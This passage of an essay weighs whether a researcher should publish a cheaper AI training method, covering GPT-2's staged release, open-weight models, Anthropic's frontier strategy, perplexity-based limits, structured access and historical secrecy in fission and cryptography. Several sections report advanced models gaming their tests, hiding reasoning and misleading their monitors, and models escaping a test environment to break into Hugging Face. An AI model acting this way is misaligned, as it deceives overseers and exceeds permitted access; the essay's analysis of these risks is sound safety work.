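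Anandkumar was right that determined outsiders could rebuild GPT-2. She had expected academics to be shut out, but academics did it, though they needed computing donated by one of the world's largest companies.

### Was GPT-2 dangerous?

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

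OpenAI's partners had found that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the better samples. When Cornell researchers asked people to score the credibility of text from different versions, the full model got 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size model got 6.72, so OpenAI judged that releasing the full model after the half-size one added little risk.

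OpenAI's report on misuse is weak evidence that releasing the full model from the start would have been safe, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months. The lack of visible misuse fits the critics' view that the danger was exaggerated, but also the view that the delay gave people time to prepare, and we can't observe what would have happened without a staged release.

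GPT-2 was also a weak system. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold in seven years. At that rate, the students' $50,000 cost would now be about $83. If publishing such a model did little harm, that is weak evidence about the effects of publishing a system that could help people make weapons. Zhang would have put that system in his destructive category anyway.

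The episode is more informative about defence. OpenAI's detectors worked better when trained on text from larger models, which supports Cohen's claim that defenders need strong generators. Detectors can be trained on samples alone, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 from each version in May. But it also found that further training of a model made its text harder to detect. Researchers need to modify the model themselves to prepare for that, which supports Zellers's point about weights.

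The resulting protection was modest. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had earlier estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of article. Out of a million articles, it would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones but also 49,500 human-written ones, so 84% of the articles it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would fall to 9%. OpenAI also warned that releasing the detector would help people evade it.

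### From GPT-2 to open-weight models

The argument about concentrated power has grown as the largest models have become more expensive. It is now mostly about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify after they have been trained. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, favoured them because start-ups could use them without depending on a closed supplier, and because many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they can't send to one. It also called them essential for rigorous academic research. Most of these reasons resemble Anandkumar's and EFF's, but the White House also hoped that American open models would become the standard in other countries.

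A company can release a model's weights and still hide how it made the model. Releasing the weights gives users some independence and lets outsiders search the model for flaws, but it does not satisfy Merton's norm. For instance, an academic who suspects that a model has memorised the answers to a test would want to see the training data. Ruth could likewise release a modest model and withhold the paper, the reverse of what OpenAI did in February 2019.

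### Which benefits need the method

Many of the benefits that defenders of openness describe would survive if Ruth did this.

| Benefit | What outsiders need | Would they need Ruth's method? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the public and legislators | Test results and samples | No |
| Finding flaws in a system | Access to the system, sometimes to its weights | Usually not |
| Building detectors and other defences | Samples, and often the weights | Usually not |
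| Checking that the 30% saving is real | The method and preferably the code | Yes, but a few referees might be enough |
| Letting small groups train models as cheaply as large ones | The method | Yes |

Structured access, which lets people study a system under certain conditions without giving them the system itself, could meet some of the requirements in the second and third rows. Zellers's objection still applies, because whoever sets the conditions can make them too strict for good research. A company may also be tempted to refuse access to its harshest critics.

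Ruth could reasonably compromise on checking by giving her code to two referees, who would run it and report whether the saving holds, though they would then know the method too. They would probably catch a badly tuned comparison, but would be less likely than a thousand strangers to notice something odd that nobody had thought to look for.

The same goes for doubts about authors' judgment. OpenAI may have overestimated the danger of GPT-2, and the student who released the Morris worm underestimated the danger of his program. If researchers judge their own work poorly, someone else should review the decision, but they can do that before the work is public. Zellers suggested that outsiders study the code of a smaller model while reviewers vote on whether to release the full one.

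The real disagreement between Ruth and the defenders of openness is in the last row of the table. Zhang valued open code because researchers could build on each other's work "in the blink of an eye". For someone worried about spam, this is mostly good news, since the people who build filters speed up too, and the public can learn to be sceptical. Ruth worries about the speed itself, and she fears her method being downloaded half a million times a month, which would be a great success for an open dataset.

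OpenAI noticed this difficulty when it first announced GPT-2. It wrote that the techniques behind the model were so central to AI research that nobody could control work on them without slowing AI progress as a whole. The paper OpenAI published would have worried someone with Ruth's fears more than the model it withheld, because the paper showed every competitor that making the same kind of model bigger produced much better results.

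A defender of openness can reply that cheaper safety experiments might help people learn to control the systems Ruth is afraid of. They can also say that large companies have the staff to find the method themselves, so her silence would mainly hold back universities and small firms. Both replies depend on facts about her method that Ruth doesn't know, especially how soon someone else would find it.

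## The case for working at the frontier and disclosing selectively

Ruth could also take her method to a company that builds the most capable AI systems and let it use the method without publishing it. She would then study the resulting models, look for ways to control them, and publish what she learned about safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has followed roughly this plan since 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 when he worked there.

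### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that safety researchers need "frontier" systems, the most capable that exist, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some remedies also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a list of written principles, which a weak model can't do well. Researchers also have to check whether remedies that work today still work on much larger models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models would produce convincing evidence.

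People who retrain a model or study its internal workings need the model itself, so renting access to another company's wouldn't be enough. Anthropic also thought somebody had to practise putting safety research into real systems quickly, which a university department can't easily do.

The company sorted its research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research looks for ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those ways work. Anthropic generally didn't publish capabilities research, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That category included work that makes language models more efficient, so under this policy Ruth could use her method at work but couldn't post it.

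Anthropic applied some of the same caution to its products. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began deploying Claude in 2023, when it says the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

The strongest version of this case concerns timing. People have called for a pause in AI development since 2023, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that a pause then would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought current models provided a lot of useful evidence and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a safety researcher who stayed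 away from the frontier would have spent years studying the wrong thing.

Anthropic's plan is hard to test, though, because it calls for building advanced models whatever the danger turns out to be. In 2023 the company described three scenarios. If safety proves easy, building does little harm. If it takes serious effort, Anthropic helps do the work. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic gathers the evidence and warns others. The company promised to act as though the worst case might be true until it had enough evidence to rule it out, but it didn't say what evidence would make it stop building.

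### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics think Anthropic has made the problem worse by competing so well. It held Claude back in 2022, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than its rivals on most common tests and which every competitor then had to match.

Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere, but he objects that their example excuses everyone else, because "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Albergotti (2025) reported both views in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

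Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) replied to this kind of criticism by describing a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Anthropic also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

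He says Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and he believes its record supports the strategy overall. He also thinks stopping would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

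Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), answers that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its competitors into both. He considers this a poor exchange because he thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can encourage better practices without being in the lead.

Both sides make a claim about what would have happened without Anthropic, which neither can observe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that dangerous systems would have arrived in four years without Anthropic and will arrive in three and a half with it. Safety research would then have to go about 14% faster (48 months ÷ 42 months ≈ 1.14) to get equally far by that date. Anthropic has probably published enough safety research to make this possible. But if its presence brings the date forward by two years,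 the work has to go twice as fast, which is much harder to believe. Amodei's evidence about recruits concerns how practices spread between companies, and it does little to show how much Anthropic speeds up either dangerous systems or safety research.

The founders had also contributed to the race before they adopted their policy. At OpenAI, several of them worked out the "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably as they get bigger and train on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3. OpenAI published the scaling laws in 2020, which gave every competitor a reason to spend more, and nobody could withdraw the findings afterwards.

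### Research that is hard to classify

Selective disclosure depends on telling safety work from capability work, but some of the most important results are both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers worried about safety helped develop it to make models do what people want. It also made chatbots much more pleasant to use, and so more profitable.

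Anthropic maintained in 2023 that RLHF was safety research, because later methods such as Constitutional AI depended on it. It also thought companies would invest more in safety if safety techniques improved their products. This is plausible, but it means a technique can pass as safety research while doing what Ruth fears. For example, a polite chatbot may attract customers who would not have paid for an unreliable one, and the company can spend the revenue on a larger model.

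Interpretability raised a similar problem. Researchers in this field try to work out what a model is computing internally. Anthropic hoped these researchers might eventually be able to recognise a model that was only pretending to behave well. But understanding why a model works may also help engineers build a better one.

Publishing only "safety" papers can still help capability researchers. In 2023, for example, a Stanford laboratory published Hyena, a design intended to handle longer texts than the transformer with less computing, and its creators credited interpretability research with helping to inspire it. Nobody knows how much later Hyena would have appeared without that research, or whether it has made dangerous systems arrive sooner.

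Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers, concluded that spring that the question had no general answer. They recommended comparing how much a result would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities. Researchers could publish widely if the benefit to capabilities was small, and otherwise show the work to a few trusted people first. Anthropic's staff described a similar procedure at the time. They weighed each release separately, treated no field as automatically safe to publish, and had a formal review for difficult cases.

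The usual argument for publishing interpretability work is that the field was small and needed recruits and critics. Twenty people working privately can check a proof, but they will struggle to train new students. The argument against publishing is that interpretability hadn't yet made any powerful model safe, so the safety benefit was as speculative as the harm. Case-by-case review is a reasonable response, but it leaves the decision to people whose careers benefit from publication or whose employer benefits from secrecy.

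In 2021, Partnership on AI made six recommendations meant to bring more people into such decisions. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to normalize discussing possible harms. It asked research leaders to consider those harms earlier in a project and to commend staff who found them. It asked conferences and journals to consider harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that seemed especially risky.

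These steps would have taken little effort, and the advice about timing is particularly good, because a team that considers misuse before it starts can choose a different project without abandoning a year's work. But someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, and the recommendations include no threshold. They are also little help in Ruth's case, since she has no research leader and could post her method without submitting it to a conference.

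### Christiano on sharing what models can do

Some people who would withhold a training method would also withhold evidence of how good the resulting model is, since impressive results attract investment. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued against withholding that evidence. The centre had a team that tested whether models were becoming dangerous, and he wanted it to publish more.

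Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, favoured releasing test tasks, scores and descriptions of what models did well and badly. If testers couldn't explain the scores without describing how they had built an "agent" (a program that lets a language model carry out a task in many steps), he would release those details too. He knew that some of this information would help people build better agents.

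His main reason was that people handle a danger badly when they underestimate it. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from thieves. It may also trust a test that the model recognized as a test, because it assumes the model can't tell tests from real use. Governments respond to evidence of what systems can do, and a reckless policy is harder to defend when that evidence is public. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

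Christiano also thought publication would speed up AI progress less than it seemed. The people pushing hardest for faster progress worked with these models every day and already knew what they could do, so published scores would mostly inform outsiders. Early investment in agents would also use up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later, when models were more dangerous. He guessed that each day of speedup from this early investment would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

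He thinks a later day is worth more because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and politicians will pay more attention. Losing a day now to gain half a day later breaks even if a later day is worth twice as much as a day now (0.5 × 2 = 1). If it is worth four times as much, speeding up now gains the equivalent of one present day. If no time is gained later, speeding up now is a loss.

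Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration. His reasoning is more useful than the number, which depends on several quantities that nobody has measured.

Ruth can't use much of the argument. Christiano thought that using up easy improvements early was a better defence of work on agents than of work on making language models more efficient, and her method makes them more efficient. Legislators would also learn very little from her paper about what current models can do.

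One of his premises has held up badly. In 2023 he thought agents might become as useful as humans before anyone saw serious "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score by cheating. By November 2026, staff at leading companies were reporting that advanced models gamed their tests and hid their reasoning. These reports weaken his case that agents are unusually safe, but they strengthen his case for publishing what agents do, since outsiders who relied on the older picture would have been badly misinformed.

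### Pachocki's "Perplexity and Intelligence"

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "Perplexity and Intelligence", which included a measurement that OpenAI uses to track its own progress. Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026).

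A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that the model hasn't trained on and look at the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

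where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. Perplexity itself is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Developers take this measurement after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions or reason at length. Pachocki thinks most of a model's abilities come from pretraining and the later stages mainly draw them out. His figures come from a sample of OpenAI's own code. The percentages below are those figures converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

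| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later upgrade | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
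| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The steps look small for such large changes in ability, partly because some of the text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. Nobody knows where the floor is. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30.

Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He feared that AI systems would soon start finding better pretraining methods themselves, perhaps producing an "avalanche" of advances as early as 2027, and he doubted that research on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

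He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One condition for crossing a limit might be having a successor to the programs that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He gave no figure for the first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) noted. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

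The most serious objection is that perplexity doesn't reflect a lot of progress. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's perplexity score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the company had learned to train models that reason at length. Pachocki conceded that such reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of this progress. It would also have encouraged companies to seek their next gains outside pretraining.

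Log-perplexity is also awkward to compare between companies, because their models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total error of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. The first gets a log-perplexity of 0.80 and the second gets 0.89. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the error per byte instead, which would remove this problem. Companies would still need to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

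Mowshowitz also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph partly reflects how the company measured it, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was small. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That is true, but Pachocki was proposing a warning sign for new abilities, and an inaccurate model can still be good at breaking into computers.

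Some people quickly followed OpenAI's example. Suleyman reported a score of 0.819 for one of Microsoft's models, which could be fairly compared with OpenAI's score because OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test text and tokens. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, but recognised that securities law might prevent this until mid-December because Anthropic had just sold shares to the public.

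A perplexity score measures how well a model predicts text but doesn't reveal how the model was built, so Ruth could publish the score of a model trained with her method without disclosing the method. The score would still help competitors a little. A company that learns that mathematical breakthroughs came at a score of around 0.76 has a target and a reason to spend money on reaching it. Bostrom described this kind of risk as an idea hazard, though OpenAI had already drawn plenty of attention to its mathematical results.

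### Access without release

Companies can also offer structured access, an idea that Toby Shevlane developed in 2022. The company keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface. The company can then limit what they do with the model, stop them from copying or altering it, and cut off anyone who abuses it. OpenAI had taken this approach with GPT-3 in 2020, after releasing GPT-2 in full.

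Structured access is a better tool against misuse than withholding a model altogether, because honest users still benefit. Unlike a full release, it can also be reversed. But Anthropic's reason for building models was that researchers can't do the most useful safety work through an interface. If that is right, outsiders can't do that work either unless the company gives them much more access than it gives its customers.

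Anthropic used a stricter version in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. In June Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and posed risks to banks and critical infrastructure. He later said that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead, as quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026).

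The restriction made sense because defenders could use the time to make repairs. A bank can fix its software in four months, but Ruth's method gives nobody anything to fix. Announcing the model also showed every rival that such abilities were within reach, although the companies close behind may have already known that.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

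Anthropic then redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, including most of the evidence METR had found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. The public still learned something important from the arrangement. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), pointed out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

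### Telling caution from commerce

Those redactions may have kept dangerous methods from spreading or valuable ones from competitors, since the same deletion would do both. A company with Ruth's method would want to hide it even if everyone there thought fears about AI were absurd, because a 30% saving is worth a lot of money. Anthropic's policy of not publishing capability research is therefore weak evidence of conscience, even if the people who wrote it were sincere.

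In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made publication harder in general. The researchers described an effort to protect Google's commercial position, although a cautious researcher might recommend the same delay. Some also said that the laboratory had held back work that made its Gemini models look worse or less safe than a rival's, and had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind disputed that it suppressed such work and said that it routinely published research on security flaws.

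The allegation about safety results reveals more about the company's motives than the embargo does. A company worried about its share price would hide both methods and failures, but one worried about harm would hide methods and be fairly open about failures, since Christiano's argument applies most strongly to bad news. Outsiders usually learn what a company has suppressed from disgruntled staff, who may know only one side of the decision.

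Cost is another clue. Delaying a product that customers want is expensive, and delaying Mythos appears to have been expensive for Anthropic. But the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, and a delay can have ordinary causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

The same doubt surrounds Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to improve safety and prevent theft, and it was also moving research onto more secure computers to protect its algorithmic secrets. A writer at techtrenches.dev objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and that only Anthropic would decide when the work was good enough to continue. The writer still believed that something had been postponed,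 because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Evaluators inside the company could check a claim like this by comparing the schedule before and after, and by reading a redacted passage to judge whether the redaction protected the public or only the company. They would need permission to report their conclusion even when they couldn't reveal the passage.

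### Models that stay inside

On 24 November 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about unreleased models they considered too hard to control. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, some employees asked whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only, and others asked whether they should train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others feared that executives would put profit first.

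The employees had two main worries. Developers reward a model for passing tests, and advanced models were learning to earn the reward by getting around the rules. Models were also increasingly hiding their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly gave misleading explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders couldn't check the details because the sources were anonymous and the models were private. But the companies didn't dismiss the problem in their public statements, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

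An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn…*, 2026).

That summer, for example, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, without any member of the public using them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet. Thieves might also steal an unreleased model, and its first outside users would then be the people least likely to follow its rules.

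For someone with Ruth's fear, the greater difficulty is that a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic was already doing this on a large scale. In November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait would not apply to safety and security work. If Ruth had brought her method to the company, the public would never have read it, but models trained with it could have been helping to design their successors after the two-week wait.

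## Does withholding a result delay anyone?

If Ruth withholds her method, she delays other people only until they steal it or reach the same result independently, which is called *rediscovery*. Withholding also works only against people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could use the method but couldn't have found it themselves. A large AI company may find it within a year, while a hobbyist with one chip couldn't do anything dangerous with it even if Ruth published it.

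Some results stay secret far longer than others. Physicists studying uranium in 1939 and 1940 tried to withhold several results, and historians have since worked out what happened to most of them.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

*Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs the story from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933, when he began looking for an atom that would release two particles when one struck it, so that each reaction could set off more. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms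 he had in mind at the time.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

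In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. It sent its papers to the journal *Physical Review* the day after Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly asked the journal to hold them.

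Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would largely determine whether a chain reaction could keep going. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to keep credit for their discoveries, but journals would delay printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts.

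The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr cooperated despite his doubts. The organisers also enlisted the editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

Joliot answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced his discovery, so it no longer seemed to be secret. He also believed in the international fellowship of scientists, needed money for research on nuclear power, and thought a bomb was many years away. Above all, he and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. On 7 April he told Szilard that he would publish, and Columbia then released its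 papers too.

The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared on 22 April. It was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own authorities. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

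Withholding the number would probably have delayed those programmes, because Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing the necessary experiment. But nobody knows by how much. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge in 1939 that a tremendously destructive bomb had come closer, so physicists elsewhere had good reason to measure the number themselves.

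### Graphite and the review committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard withheld a paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard told the government's uranium committee that a physicist who had not yet made a name for himself shouldn't have to make this sacrifice without compensation. He suggested a fund to top up salaries, but the committee did almost nothing.

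In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a "moderator", a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. They found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

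German scientists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Other historians think the secrecy mattered less. The German result was misleading because the graphite contained impurities, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked this out in 1941. Mark Walker, who studied the German project's records, argued that the army stayed with heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite seemed too expensive. Fermi's figure might have made the expense look worthwhile, but the Germans had other problems. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian said that when the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg what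 he needed for a bomb, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

Even if the secret delayed Germany, it did so because German physicists made a mistake that nobody at Columbia could have foreseen. A more careful experiment in 1940 would have made Fermi's silence useless within months.

Another withheld result probably stayed secret for only weeks. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which the Americans later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay his paper. But in June two physicists in Berkeley published the first step of the same process without realising its connection to fission, and in July the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested a similar route to a bomb in a report for the army.

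Physicists as far away as Britain protested about the Berkeley paper. Gregory Breit, who chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the US National Research Council, had already begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated them by mail, let the harmless ones through and withheld the rest. It expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks Breit had stopped all sensitive American publication on fission. The government took no part, and the United States was not yet at war.

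Szilard had failed with a similar plan a year earlier. But by June 1940 German troops were overrunning France, and people who would have opposed censorship six months before now accepted it. Breit also held an official post and could control nearly all the important papers through a few journals. Ruth has no comparable control, because any AI researcher can post a paper without going through an editor.

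### What Flerov noticed

Withholding results can itself reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own, according to an account in The New York Review of Books based on Holloway's research.

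The letter probably didn't change much, though it makes a good story against secrecy. According to Holloway's account at the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Moscow already had a British report, delivered by a spy in October 1941, which found that a bomb was feasible. The security chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected a trap, and the government had more urgent worries because the German army was approaching Moscow. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. He made it a top priority only after the bombing of Hiroshima persuaded him, and no review committee could have kept the bombing secret.

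Flerov's inference is still a warning to groups that withhold results. If a few famous people stop publishing on one subject, an observant rival will ask why. But Ruth isn't famous and has never published on the method, so nobody will notice that she is withholding a result.

The Soviet bomb project also combined published research, rediscovery and theft. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, who had wondered whether to publish it. Peierls and Otto Frisch had reached a similar conclusion in a secret British memorandum in 1940, so this secret lasted about a year. Spies then supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied and tested in August 1949, four years after the Americans tested theirs. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have proceeded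 without the intelligence, though more slowly.

Stolen information was less useful for the hydrogen bomb. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reports that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on early American designs that didn't work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in the spring of 1951. Soviet scientists kept working on a version of the failed design and reached their own equivalent of the Teller–Ulam idea only in early 1954. The idea stayed secret from one of the best-funded weapons programmes in the world for about three years, and the stolen designs may have helped delay the Soviet scientists.

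### Codes found twice

Cryptographers have also made the same discoveries independently, and in their case no world war complicates the comparison. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key first. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a different one soon afterwards. GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence world until 1997.

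By then the secret had long been useless. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published essentially the same method as Cocks's. So outsiders took about six years to catch up with Ellis, four with Cocks and two with Williamson. They didn't know anyone had got there first, so they had no hint that a search would succeed.

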